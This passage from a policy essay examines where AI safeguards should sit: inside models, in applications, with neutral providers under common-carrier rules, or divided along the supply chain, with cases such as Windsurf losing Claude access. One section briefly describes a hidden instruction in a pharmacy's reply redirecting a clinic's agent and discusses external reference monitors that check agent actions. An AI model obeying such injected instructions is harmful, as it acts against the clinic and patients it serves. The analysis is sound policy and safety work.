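Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make some exceptions. They think developers should train models to refuse to generate sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They put the reproduction of memorised copyrighted text in the same category. They had also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew this example after a reader pointed out that the model has no way to verify consent. They still think it is reasonable for a model to refuse all nudes,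 because honest users would lose much less than if it refused all emails. By this reasoning, a developer may sensibly put a limit in the model even when the model lacks the context, provided that wrong refusals do little damage.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor recommend

They mainly recommend putting most defences against misuse outside the model, at the points where attackers use its output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. Many of these defences are also outside the AI product. The note-taking firm, for instance, doesn't control the mail server of somebody who receives a phishing email.

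They also want people to judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what existing models and other tools allow. They and their colleagues had found that open models added little risk in automated searches for software vulnerabilities, but substantial risk in the creation of intimate images without consent. The software finding dates from early 2024, when models were far worse at this work, so it should not be applied to current ones.

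The other two recommendations concern red teaming, in which testers try to make a system cause harm. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is pointless to ask whether someone can misuse a model, since the answer is always yes. They would rather testers find out what attackers will soon be able to do, such as automating a whole hacking campaign, so that defenders can prepare. They also want outsiders to lead this work, because developers have an incentive not to look for such attacks. A developer that builds a powerful attack with its own model may have no way to prevent it, and would then have to admit that it is knowingly releasing a model that can do this.

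If safety were a property of the model, a developer could be held liable only when its guarantee of safety failed. Without such a guarantee, Narayanan and Kapoor call the question of responsibility "extremely messy" and say there is no good understanding of how to allocate liability for misuse. As a start, they would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. A host may see hundreds of requests from one account, which give an investigator much more evidence than a single email does. But a host is upstream of the application, so even these critics of model-level safety would not leave everything to the firm that builds the product.

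Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that downstream defences burden everyone other than the developers. For example, people can no longer assume that a realistic video is authentic, and have to learn other ways of checking. They believe developers have a moral duty to bear some of this burden, but they see no legal tool that would make developers do so.

### Safety for a stated use

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly leave accidents to other writers. Safety engineers, who have dealt with accidents in cars, aircraft and factories for decades, usually assess a whole system in the setting where people will use it. For a self-driving car, the setting includes the roads, speed limits and weather. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this approach "downstream safety" and contrasts it with "upstream safety", which covers dangers that do not depend on one application,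 such as a model evading human control or explaining how to make a bomb.

Similar robots might work in a factory and in a care home. Factory workers can be trained to keep clear of a machine, and a fence can keep them out of its reach. A care-home resident may be frail or confused, and the robot may have to touch her. An engineer can therefore infer little about safety in one place from a robot's safe behaviour in the other.

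Engineers often write a safety case to show that a system is safe enough. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, for a particular use in a particular setting. In a safety case for the clinic's scribe, the note-taking firm would have to state which kinds of consultation it covers, in which languages, how noisy the room may be and who checks the notes. If the firm sold the product to a heart clinic in the Netherlands, it would need new evidence. The model developer cannot write this document in advance because it doesn't know about either clinic. But it can report how often the model misspells drug names in a test, and the firm can use that result in its own argument.

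The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* says that system safety engineering must cover every part of a general-purpose AI system and the broader context it operates in. But it adds that some of these methods come from traditional AI and need more work before they fit general-purpose models.

Engineers also rank safeguards by how much they rely on people behaving well, using the hierarchy of controls. Removing the hazard ranks first, followed by replacing it with something less dangerous, technical barriers, rules and training, and finally protective equipment. The clinic could remove one hazard by using a product that leaves doses out of its drafts and makes the doctor type them. A technical barrier would compare each dose with the patient's record and prevent her from signing until she confirms any change. Telling doctors to read carefully is only a rule, and it depends on someone who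 may have twelve more patients to see. Controls in the application therefore need not leave everything to the user.

This ranking does not always favour the application. For example, only the model developer can filter the training data, which is meant to remove a hazard before the model can learn it. The University of York's *AI Guardrails* (2024) asks whether the popular idea of guardrails is too simple, and draws on safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk.

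McDermid and colleagues suggest that another engineering concept, common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards at once, could help people judge how strong AI guardrails are. If the note-taking firm uses the same model to write a note and to check it, a drug name that confused the model the first time may well confuse it again, so the check may add little protection. An ordinary program that looks up the dose in the patient's record would fail for different reasons. The same concern applies to a firm that builds its product on Claude and also uses Claude as the moderation filter, as Anthropic suggests.

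### How a model differs from a network

An important weakness in the comparison is that a network carries content someone else has written, while a model produces its own. The file-transfer program can use a checksum to check almost perfectly whether a copy matches the original file. The clinic has a recording, but a checksum can't show whether a note summarizes it well, so somebody has to judge whether the note left out anything important.

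The person who judges will sometimes be wrong, and omissions are particularly hard to notice because there is nothing on the page to question. If the doctor misses one error in ten and stays as careful as before, halving the errors in the drafts will roughly halve those in the signed notes. A more reliable network only saves time in the file transfer, but a more accurate model also improves the final result in the clinic, so its developer has more to contribute than the end-to-end argument would suggest.

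Someone who misuses a model, for example to commit fraud, is at one of the ends and won't install a safeguard against his own plan. The note-taking firm and the clinic, by contrast, both want correct notes, much as the sender and receiver in the file transfer both want a correct copy. A defence against misuse therefore has to be at the victim's end, as an email scanner is, or somewhere in between. For some harms, such as the release of an engineered virus in a town, there is no useful defence at the victim's end.

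Saltzer and colleagues allowed for something like this when they discussed encryption. They argued that an application should encrypt its own messages because it cannot be sure that the network will protect them. But they added that a network might still encrypt all traffic as "one more firewall", to stop a misbehaving user or program from deliberately sending out information in readable form. Their main argument is about services that the endpoints want, and it gives much less guidance about restricting endpoints that somebody else doesn't trust.

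### What this leaves for the model

The end-to-end argument shows that safeguards in the model cannot be sufficient when harm depends on facts the model does not have, but those safeguards can still be useful. If a model got every fifth drug name wrong, the doctor's review would be so slow that she might as well write the notes herself, just as an unreliable network can make a file transfer impossible.

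In 1998 Saltzer, Reed and Clark published a broader version of their principle, which Clark and Blumenthal quote. Under this version, a network layer should perform a function only if everyone who uses the layer needs it and the layer can perform it completely. If we apply this test to models, the nebivolol check fails, because most products have nothing to do with prescriptions and the model doesn't know what the doctor decided. A refusal to make sexual images of children comes much closer to passing, because no legitimate product needs such images and they are harmful in any setting.

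The test seems to give the wrong answer for instructions on making viruses more lethal. Almost no product needs them, but no current method completely removes a model's ability to provide them. Applied strictly, the test would therefore take the safeguard out of the model. But an incomplete barrier against a disaster is still worth having if nobody downstream will provide a complete one. Saltzer and colleagues could accept imperfect networks because the file-transfer program was going to check the file anyway.

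If each application developer builds every safeguard itself, thousands of firms will repeat the same work, and some will do it badly. If the model developer builds a safeguard into the weights, it will also cause wrong refusals in products that do not need it. Application developers could instead share safeguards. For example, several makers of medical scribes could use the same dose-checking program, and products for lawyers could leave it out.

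### When an agent is at the end

The agent that books appointments and sends prescriptions acts on the clinic's behalf, but a hidden instruction in a pharmacy's reply might change what it does. This makes it harder to say where the endpoint is. Clark and Blumenthal worried about a similar problem with spyware, since a user who cannot trust her own computer has no reliable place to check anything else.

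Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, apply the end-to-end test to data that an agent sends out. They treat the agent as the endpoint. It cannot reliably prevent leaks by itself, because an attacker who has manipulated the agent has also manipulated the system that is supposed to stop the leak. They therefore enforce controls outside the agent, at a point that all outgoing traffic must pass through. In their view this follows the end-to-end argument, even though it puts a control in the network.

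One could also treat the clinic as the endpoint and the agent as one of its tools. The checkpoint would still be outside the agent, but the clinic, or a firm it has chosen, should then set the rules. This fits the trust-to-trust version better and keeps a cloud company from deciding which pharmacies a doctor may use.

The Next Web's opinion article *Aligning the model was never going to govern it* reaches a similar conclusion from a 1972 study for the US Air Force. The study described a "reference monitor", a component that decides whether to allow each action. It has to be tamperproof, check every access and be small enough for people to verify completely. A large language model does not meet these conditions, so the article recommends a small separate program that checks each action the model proposes and keeps a log. The article also notes that an auditor cannot learn from even a perfectly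 aligned model who used it, on what data and under whose policy, because those are facts about how an organisation deployed it.

For the clinic, such a program could block prescriptions to unknown pharmacies and hold every dose change until the doctor confirms it. But it could not determine whether the nebivolol dose should go up or down.

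## The case for treating models as neutral infrastructure

If most controls belong in the application and its setting, the company that supplies the model may only need to sell the same service to every lawful customer on fair terms, as a telephone company does. People who take this view tend to worry more about how the model's owner will treat its customers than about how customers will use the model. The note-taking firm cannot afford to train its own model. If the model developer launched a competing medical scribe, it could cut the firm off or slow its service, and clinics might lose a product that worked well.

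### What carriers and utilities owe their customers

A common carrier is a business that offers to carry goods, people or messages for the general public. In English and American law it has a duty to serve, so it must accept anyone who asks and can pay unless it has a good reason to refuse. It also may not discriminate unreasonably. A railway can charge more for a heavier load, but it can't charge one farmer double because a director of the railway owns the farm next door. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) note in *AI Neutrality*, a report for a policy centre at Vanderbilt University, that English courts have placed a similar duty on inns since at least the fourteenth century.

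Companies that supply water, gas or electricity usually have both duties, and a regulator also approves their prices and standards of service. A second set of pipes down the same street would be wasteful, so most customers have only one supplier and can't threaten to leave.

American lawmakers extended the older duties to each new way of sending messages. *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (2026), given to a US Senate subcommittee, describes how the telegraph company Samuel Morse set up in 1846 promised to serve customers in order of arrival, "without regard to sex, wealth, or station", except that government messages could go first in a public emergency. New York put a similar rule into law in 1848. In 1879 Connecticut extended its telegraph law to telephones by adding the words "or telephone".

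These duties did not always come with protection from lawsuits. A carter who lost a customer's crate generally had to pay for it, even if he had been careful. But messages can do harm through their content, and a telegraph clerk who must accept every lawful message can't check whether each one is true. If the company had to pay for every libel it transmitted, it would start reading messages and turning customers away, which would defeat the duty to serve. American courts therefore largely protected such companies from liability for their customers' words. In 1974, New York's highest court held that a telephone company was not liable for defamatory recordings that a customer played to callers, even though the company knew about them. Regulators also let telephone companies limit what they owed for a failed call, because the customer's loss could be thousands of times the price of the call.

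Reid (2024), in *Uncommon Carriage*, argues that there is no coherent body of common carriage law to apply. Writing about social media, Reid separates the question of who counts as a carrier from the questions of which rules a carrier should follow and how far free-speech law permits those rules. These distinctions are also helpful for AI models, because lawmakers need not adopt or reject the rules as a package. A legislature could ban unfair discrimination by model developers without setting their prices or protecting them from lawsuits over what their models write.

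### Windsurf loses Claude

Advocates of neutrality most often cite the case of Windsurf, a start-up whose coding agent wrote and edited software at a user's request. Users could choose among models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude. In April 2025 the press reported that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, was in talks to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, and in early May that OpenAI and Windsurf had agreed on a deal.

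About a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice that it would withdraw nearly all the capacity it supplied directly for the Claude 3.x models. In its announcement, now listed as Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025) because Cognition later bought the company, Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay for the capacity. It could still get some from other hosts, but not enough at such short notice. Windsurf stopped offering these models directly to free and trial users and cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as an alternative. Users could still connect their own Anthropic accounts.

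Anthropic gave two reasons for cutting Windsurf's access to Claude, and neither concerned safety. A spokesperson said the company was prioritising capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said at a conference that week, "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), Kaplan also pointed to a shortage of computing power, which new infrastructure from Amazon would ease.

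Ramzanali and Rajan suspect a further motive, since Anthropic was selling its own coding agent, Claude Code, to the same kinds of customers. Later events count somewhat against this. VentureBeat's *Remaining Windsurf team and tech acquired by Cognition, makers of Devin* recounts that OpenAI's purchase fell through and Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and several senior researchers. On 14 July Cognition, which makes a coding agent called Devin, announced that it was buying the rest of the company. In the announcement, Cognition advertised its new product as having "full access to the latest Claude models", and two days later paying users could use Claude Sonnet 4 directly. Since Cognition also competed with Claude Code, Anthropic's behaviour fits Kaplan's explanation better than a plan to cut off rival coding agents, although the motive may not matter to a customer who loses access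 for six weeks.

The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's own summary, *Net Neutrality for AI*, concedes that some might see a refusal to help OpenAI as normal, even healthy, competition. But Windsurf was not the only case. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI in August 2025 for using Claude to test GPT-5 before its launch. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked xAI, which had been reaching Claude through Cursor, another company's coding tool. Anthropic's commercial terms forbade customers to build a competing product or service without its approval. Read broadly, those terms could cover the note-taking firm as soon as Anthropic decided to sell a note-taking tool. Google and OpenAI had narrower terms against building competing models.

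### Which refusals the proposed law would allow

Ramzanali and Rajan want Congress to pass a neutrality rule for models, similar to the net neutrality rules that the law professor Tim Wu proposed for broadband companies in 2003. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) make the same argument more briefly in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*. Wheeler once chaired the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone and broadband companies. Ramzanali and Wheeler accept that model developers will build applications, and object only when a developer uses control of the model to hold back other people's applications. They add that the European Union already bans much of this conduct by the largest digital platforms, but that the European Commission recently decided not to extend those rules to generative AI.

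*AI Neutrality* includes sample legislation that would bar a provider from "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similarly situated customers. The ban covers prices, access, speed, usage limits, reliability and which model versions each customer can use. The provider's own products count as customers, so Anthropic could not give Claude Code better service than Windsurf without a good reason. It could still charge more for faster service, as long as the terms were fair.

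Some practices are banned outright. The provider may not:

- make customers buy an unrelated product to get the model;
- favour its own businesses or partners when computing power is short;
- charge customers for switching to another model or for using several;
- use private business information from a customer's application to compete with it.

These bans do not contain the word "unreasonable", so a shortage of computing power would not excuse reserving it for Claude Code. Providers would also have to publish their prices and their policies on refusing service.

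The sample law always lets a provider refuse companies that a foreign adversary controls and those on US government lists for sanctions, export controls or risks to national security, intelligence or law enforcement. A provider may also obey court orders and other laws. Any other refusal has to satisfy the general rule, so the provider must show either that it had a reasonable ground or that the customer was not in the same position as those it continued to serve. Refusing a customer for non-payment would surely satisfy it. Ramzanali and Rajan think Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf would not, but a court would first have to decide whether a firm that a rival is about to buy is "similarly situated" to one with no pending sale.

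Ramzanali and Rajan treat safety less carefully. In the body of their report, they call for exceptions covering unlawful activity and misuse that creates fraud or security risks, but their sample text doesn't quite provide them. It lists things the law does not require a provider to do, the last of which is to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". Taken literally, this means only that the neutrality law creates no duty to stop criminals, not that a provider may refuse to serve them. The wording is probably a slip, and a court would very likely find it reasonable to cut off a fraudster. But a provider sued for suspending a paying customer on mere suspicion would have to rely on the general rule, with no clear exception to point to.

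The draft also defines a foundation model too broadly, since almost any machine-learning program would qualify, and it sets no minimum size for the provider. A tiny company that rents out a program for recognising drug names would have the same duties as Google, which is hard to reconcile with an argument about gatekeepers. The draft has no general duty to serve, because Ramzanali and Rajan modelled it on the part of American telephone law that bans discrimination. A developer could therefore probably stop selling to outsiders altogether. But if it kept its newest model for its own products, it might be unlawfully favouring them, even if it wanted a few months to look for dangers before letting outsiders build on the model.

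The sample law neither requires safety tests nor limits anyone's liability. In testimony in July 2026, Ramzanali asked for both a ban on discrimination and mandatory government testing before release. At least for this advocate, then, neutrality supplements the developer's safety duties rather than replacing them.

In *LLMs should be common carriers*, the blogger vrypan (2026) argues that customers should be able to use a model's answers for any lawful purpose, including distillation, which means training a new model to imitate them. vrypan expects prices to rise as a result, because developers could no longer afford to sell answers below cost, and considers this a fair trade. However, a distilled copy may have much of the original's ability without the filters and account monitoring that the original's host applies. A right to distil would need to address this safety problem, which the post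 does not do.

### Whether the market needs a rule

*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) rejects the economic premise behind utility regulation. A natural monopoly exists when one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than two could. The paper's example is a single factory that could make all the ping-pong balls in the world. A second factory would be a waste, and price competition would prevent either owner from recovering the cost of building theirs.

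Training a leading model is also expensive and using it is cheap, so the comparison with infrastructure looks natural. Goldstein and Salib reply that a firm can match the best model six months later for a fraction of the cost. They add that developers now improve models mainly by having them practise on problems with checkable answers, so a company with millions of users gains less from their data than a social network does. Customers also like different models for different jobs, which leaves room for several suppliers.

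Some opponents of regulating AI like a utility think it would be a disaster because nobody, including the experts, can predict which technical approach will work, so a regulator setting quality standards would have to guess. They also think a period of high profits for the leader may be useful, since it rewards the investment and competitors soon catch up. They would do nothing about market power for now, but they support regulation against dangers such as biological weapons.

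Much of this does not apply to the neutrality proposal. Ramzanali and Rajan do not want a regulator to set prices or choose technical standards. Goldstein and Salib also leave out vertical integration to keep their analysis simple, but that is the situation neutrality rules address. Ramzanali and Rajan add that a temporary lead can do permanent damage. Six months is a long time for a start-up that has lost its main supplier, even if it is a short time for the industry.

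The more direct objection is that customers can switch models. The Brookings article, which supports a neutrality rule, admits that refusing to supply a competitor may fail when several developers offer equally good models and cheap open-weight ones are available. Windsurf was offering Gemini within days. The reply is that only a few developers lead the market, all of them are moving into applications, and their terms would let each of them refuse a competitor. Switching is also harder for some products. A programmer can change models from a menu, but the note-taking firm would have to test a new model on drug names, revise its system prompt and update its safety case.

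ICLE, an American centre for law and economics, raises another objection to net neutrality, arguing that common-carrier rules for broadband would ban services some customers want, such as paid priority. The objection also applies to models, though the AI proposal partly avoids it by allowing different tiers of service. The proposal would still make unusual deals riskier, because a provider that gave one hospital a special arrangement might have to justify the difference to every other hospital.

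### What the telephone comparison supports

The telephone is the favourite comparison of people who want neutral models. In *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?*, Lawrence, then policy director of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, called it a "highly imperfect analogy" that is still useful. Both industries need enormous investment before serving their first customer, and each additional call or query then costs little. Yet the United States ended up with several competing mobile networks. Lawrence concludes that high fixed costs do not by themselves rule out competition among model developers. His position is closer to Goldstein and Salib's than to that of people who want AI run as a single regulated utility.

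His case for open access comes from the years before that competition. AT&T's Bell System provided more than 85% of local telephone service and 82% of telephone equipment, and it forbade customers to attach other companies' devices to its lines. Thomas Carter, a Texan, sold one such device, the Carterfone, which connected a two-way radio to a telephone so that people on ranches and oil fields could take calls. AT&T argued that because it was responsible for the network, it had to control everything attached to it. In 1968 the FCC ruled against AT&T, allowing it to keep out devices that harmed the network but not to ban harmless ones.

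AT&T then required customers to rent a protective connector from the company. In the 1970s the FCC replaced this requirement with published technical standards. Any manufacturer could register a device that passed the tests, and customers could plug it into a standard jack. Lawrence credits the Carterfone decision and the changes that followed with new inventions, including the fax machine, the answering machine and the computer modem, and reports that the number of equipment makers nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972. He suggests that standard interfaces between models and applications might have a similar effect, even if few companies make the models.

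The episode is also a useful precedent for safety. AT&T had some reason for concern, because a faulty device could put a dangerous voltage on the line and injure a repair worker. The mistake was letting a company that sold its own telephones decide what was dangerous. Once there was a public test, nobody had to trust AT&T or the device makers. An equivalent test for an AI application would be much harder to write, because nobody can measure the harm a chatbot might do as easily as a voltage.

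Lawrence also disputes that the police can only deal with a few suppliers. The three largest American mobile operators together receive thousands of requests a day from law enforcement agencies, and smaller operators receive them too. The companies have set up special centres to answer these requests, and Congress has passed detailed laws on what the police may ask for and when they need a judge's approval. Lawrence expects cooperation on AI to focus more on detecting malicious users and blocking or monitoring them. However, cooperation with telephone companies took decades of legislation and a lot of money to establish. It also depends on the companies keeping records, so the same approach does not help with an open-weight model on a private computer.

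Lawrence's main reservation is that telephone networks are "passive pipes", while a model produces content itself. This difference also weakened the end-to-end comparison. The old reason for protecting carriers from lawsuits was that they could not be expected to judge other people's messages. That reason fits poorly when no other person wrote the message. A developer might deserve some protection where a customer supplied the harmful content and the model only translated it, but it is harder to see why neutrality towards customers should excuse an error that the model introduced.

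### Electricity and gas

Electricity seems a better comparison for people who want to keep safety controls out of the model. An American household socket supplies about 120 volts, whether it powers a lamp or a ventilator. The electricity company doesn't need to know which. Independent laboratories test appliances against published standards, and electricians follow separate rules for wiring. If a badly made toaster starts a fire, people usually blame its manufacturer.

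This division works because the electricity supply is standard. A laboratory can test a toaster once and know what the socket will deliver in five years' time. The note-taking firm can't rely on its model in the same way, because updates change it and even the same version can give different answers to the same request. A laboratory could test the scribe on one version, but an update would make some of the results out of date. For the comparison to fit, the upstream developer would have to take on duties of its own by keeping old versions available for longer and warning customers about changes.

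Electricity companies also do more for safety than the comparison suggests. They install equipment that cuts the power when something goes wrong, and in many places they will not connect a new building until an inspector has approved its wiring. The inspection is a condition of access, but it applies to everyone, and its result does not depend on the company's commercial plans.

Natural gas has a safeguard in the product itself. The gas has almost no smell, so companies add a chemical that smells of rotten eggs or cabbage. In March 1937, odourless gas leaked and collected under a school in New London, Texas, and exploded, killing about 300 pupils and teachers. Texas soon passed a law requiring gas companies to add an odorant. Federal rules now require that a person with a normal sense of smell can readily detect gas from local distribution lines when it makes up about 1% of the air, which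 is one-fifth of the lowest concentration that can explode. Operators must test samples regularly.

The odorant is compatible with equal service because every household gets it and the company need not ask how anyone plans to use the gas. It does not replace precautions in the home, since it works only if someone notices the smell and opens a window. Certain industrial plants on older long-distance lines can receive gas without the odorant if it would spoil the product or interfere with a chemical reaction.

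A model can have safeguards of this kind. If the developer trains it to refuse detailed help with making viruses deadlier, every customer gets the same refusal, so the developer is not discriminating between them. Ramzanali and Rajan propose neutrality between customers, which does not oblige a model to answer every question. Unlike a smell, a refusal stops people from doing something, so honest researchers might need an exception like the one for industrial plants. A warning passed down the chain would match the odorant even more closely. For example, the host could use a marker to alert the note-taking firm that its filter had removed part of a transcript.

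### Dangerous customers and convenient excuses

Equal treatment becomes difficult when a safeguard depends on who is asking. A developer may want to offer a less restricted model to approved virologists, or suspend an account after a series of alarming requests. Under a strict duty to serve, it might have to wait until someone proved that the customer had broken the law. A model can answer in seconds, so the customer could have dangerous information months before an investigation ended. The duty would also stop developers from refusing lawful uses on principle, including the military uses that Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over.

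The Wire Act of 1961 offers one way around this problem for American telephone companies. If a law enforcement agency notifies a company in writing that a customer is using a line for illegal gambling, the company must give the customer reasonable notice and disconnect the line. The company is then not liable for damages, and the customer can ask a court to restore the service. The decision belongs to an authority with no commercial interest in the telephone service or the gambling. For models, however, the police would usually learn of the danger from the host, which is also best placed to act quickly. A workable rule would probably have to let the host suspend an account first and justify it afterwards.

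A company with this power can invent a safety reason for a commercial decision. Besanson and Celani (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, argue that a company can hurt a rival without cutting it off. It can make the rival's requests wait slightly longer or fail slightly more often, or withhold new features, and then blame capacity, safety or the prevention of abuse. Outsiders can't easily see how the company arranges its queues, so the rival may not know that others get better service.

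Besanson and Celani propose an audit for companies that many applications depend on and that also sell competing products. The auditor would send repeated requests to compare the service the company's own products receive with the service similar customers receive in the same region and at the same price level. A gap of more than about 15% in the slowest response times or in the rate of refused requests would need an explanation if it lasted a week. Some gaps would be innocent, since a company's own product may run on computers closer to the model. The auditor would look for differences that remain after allowing for this and that no documented, objective rule explains.

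A similar comparison could expose some false safety claims. If the developer suspended the note-taking firm for letting users ask about lethal doses, an auditor could check whether the developer's own scribe answered the same questions. The developer could also publish its grounds for suspension in advance and offer a quick appeal to someone outside the company. These measures would have made little difference to Windsurf, since Anthropic never claimed that Windsurf was unsafe, but they would make it harder for another developer to use safety as an excuse.

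It would not settle every case. An auditor can measure delays without reading any consultations, but checking whether misuse was the real reason for a suspension means reading the requests that led to it. In the note-taking firm's case, those requests would contain patients' words.

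## The case for dividing duties along the supply chain

Several parties could have made the error in the nebivolol note less likely, but none could have ruled it out alone. Supporters of dividing the duties think the law should start from this fact instead of holding one party responsible and excusing the rest.

### What each party would answer for

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) states that responsibility should follow each party's contribution to a risk, its knowledge, its control and its capacity to prevent harm. On its own, this principle would reward ignorance, since a firm that never looked for problems would bear little responsibility for them. Each party therefore also needs a duty to find out what it reasonably can and pass on what the next party needs.

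Brown turns this into four headings for regulators. Transparency covers what information each party can provide. Incentives cover who has the most reason to deal with a risk, and how a regulator can strengthen that reason without raising the overall cost. Efficacy covers who is best placed to act, which may be several parties together. Accountability, in Brown's sense, covers what contracts can settle and where they fall short.

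The headings can point to different parties for the same fault. If the model confuses two drug names, the clinic will probably notice first, but only the model developer can retrain the model. The note-taking firm could lose customers, yet it probably rents the model on standard terms that it could not negotiate. Under a sensible division, the clinic would report the error, the firm would add a check and pass the report on, and the developer would investigate and warn its other customers. Brown cites a similar proposal from Stanford researchers, in which users of a model could report its failures publicly, as programmers report software bugs, and the developer would tell users whenever it changed or withdrew the model. Notifying users is difficult with open-weight models, because the developer may not know who has a copy.

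Brown also gives an example from recruitment. A software firm fine-tunes a general-purpose model to assess job applicants and sells the result to employers. Only the model developer has enough access to test the original model for bias, so it is responsible for that test. The software firm must test its own version because it has changed the model. The employer has duties under equality law, and can meet them more easily if it receives the test results in a form it can show to a regulator.

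New York's highest court faced a similar problem in 1916 in *MacPherson v. Buick*, a case Brown cites. A wheel on Donald MacPherson's car had collapsed and injured him. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, but the court held that Buick should have run simple tests on the parts before selling the car. Neither the buyer nor the dealer could observe the manufacturing process.

Brown uses the case to support duties on companies further up the chain. But Buick assembled its cars partly from other firms' components, so its closest counterpart is arguably the note-taking firm, not the model developer. Buick could have inspected the wheel, whereas the firm can test a rented model's answers but can't inspect its weights. The case therefore supports asking the firm to test what it can, but it doesn't settle who should deal with faults that no customer could find.

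### How far each party can see

In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) call the limit of what a party can see of the supply chain its "accountability horizon". A company generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms they deal with, but often nothing further. The clinic knows the note-taking firm and may know which cloud company hosts the model, but it probably doesn't know who labelled the training data. Cobbe and colleagues say that typically nobody has overall control of the chain.

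This makes it hard to assess risks, because the assessor needs to know both how one firm made the model and where another will use it. Cobbe and colleagues think that in many cases nobody knows enough about both, and that rules based on risk management are therefore arguably unsuitable. This is also a problem for dividing duties, because if two firms each do half of a risk assessment, somebody still has to combine the halves.

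Cobbe and colleagues suggest some ways to help companies see further along the supply chain. Suppliers could check their customers' identities and purposes, as banks do, and engineers could track data as it moves between companies. The law could require firms to disclose their arrangements with one another. But they admit that customer checks and monitoring for misuse extend this view by only one or two steps, and that the underlying problem is hard to overcome.

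Supporters of dividing duties also stress that the parties have unequal power. A large provider barely depends on any one customer, while the customer may be unable to run its product without that provider. The provider can therefore use its contract to reserve the right to change or withdraw the service and to disclaim responsibility for what happens when people use it. If duties simply followed contracts, they would tend to fall on the party with the least bargaining power.

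Cobbe and colleagues explain that when the EU's Court of Justice decides who is responsible under data protection law, it looks at who actually influences the handling of personal data, whatever the contract says. In a 2019 case, a German clothing retailer had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, and the button sent visitors' data to Facebook. The court held that the retailer shared responsibility for collecting and sending the data, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. This is close to the division principle, but Cobbe and colleagues doubt that it transfers easily to AI, because firms that share responsibility for data must agree who does what, and two firms in an AI supply chain may never have heard of each other.

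### The precedent from cloud computing

Cloud companies have divided security duties with their customers for years under the shared responsibility model. AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud, which covers the buildings, the machines and the software that keeps customers apart. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, which includes protecting its own data and choosing the settings that control who can access it. The division depends on the service. A customer who rents a bare virtual machine has to update its operating system, while one who rents a ready-made database usually does not.

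The arrangement tends to fail where the cloud company's duties end and the customer's begin. Many customers have left stored files open to the whole internet, sometimes because they assumed the cloud company had secured them. The company had supplied the setting to do so and assumed customers would use it.

In 2019 an attacker exploited a misconfigured firewall to reach data that the bank Capital One kept on AWS, including records of about 100 million people in the United States. AWS maintained that its own systems had worked as designed, and a banking regulator fined Capital One $80 million. Two US senators nevertheless asked for an investigation of Amazon, arguing that it should have known about this type of attack and that its competitors had already built in a defence. AWS introduced an optional defence later that year, and in 2023 it also began blocking public access to new storage areas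 by default.

Capital One was responsible for its firewall under the agreed division of duties, so the fine went to the right party. But fining one bank did not protect the others, whereas AWS could make the same mistake less likely for all its customers by changing a default setting. A written division of duties therefore shouldn't stop the upstream company from fixing a problem that keeps occurring on its customers' side.

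AI products make the boundary harder to draw. An investigator can check whether a storage setting was open or closed, but if an AI scribe raises a dose by mistake, the cause may be the model, the system prompt, a noisy recording or some combination of these. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) points out that a firm may be unable to predict how its changes will interact with other firms' parts, or to trace a fault to one of them.

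### Several safeguards with one blind spot

Defence in depth is another reason to divide safety work among several parties. It helps less if their safeguards fail for the same reasons.

In a hypothetical example, a product has three safeguards: the model's training to refuse, the host's filter and the application's own filter. Each misses 10% of harmful requests. If they fail independently, then out of 10,000 harmful requests, 1,000 get past the first safeguard, 100 get past the second and 10 get past all three, so the product misses 0.1%.

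Now suppose that each safeguard still misses 10%, but 500 requests, or 5% of all requests, get past all three for the same reason. For instance, they might look like ordinary business emails, and all three safeguards might check only the text. Each safeguard also misses 500 of the other 9,500 requests, or about 5.3%. If these failures are independent, only about one of the 9,500 gets past all three. The product therefore misses about 501 requests, or 5%, which is 50 times as many as before.

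| Invented example: 10,000 harmful requests | Independent failures | One shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by each safeguard, tested alone | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Missed by all three together | 10 | About 501 |
| After adding a fourth filter with the same blind spot | At least 1 | At least 500 |
| After adding an independent fourth safeguard that misses 10% | 1 | About 50 |

Testing each safeguard separately would give the same result in both cases, so three companies could each truthfully report a 90% success rate without knowing how often the whole product fails. Somebody therefore has to test the safeguards together, and *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* calls for audits that examine the relationships between components as well as the components themselves.

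In this example, another filter that reads the same text would add almost nothing against the shared blind spot. A check that uses different information, such as an email scanner that follows the link or a host's record of everything an account has requested, could catch most of the 500. Parties at different layers often have different information, which is a reason to spread safeguards among them. But safeguards run by different parties can still fail together, since the host and the application developer may build their filters on the same model.

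### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The EU's AI Act is the fullest attempt to write such a division into law. It calls a company a "provider" if it develops a model or a product and puts it on the market under its own name. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, explains that one company can be the provider of a model and another the provider of the system built on it, each with its own duties.

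Suppose the note-taking firm starts selling to a heart clinic in the Netherlands. Under the Act, the model developer is then the provider of the model, the firm is the provider of the AI system, and the clinic is the deployer. The Act has no separate category for hosts, although a host may fall into one of the others. This gap is odd because hosts can see so much of the traffic.

| Party | Main duties | When they apply |
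|---|---|---|
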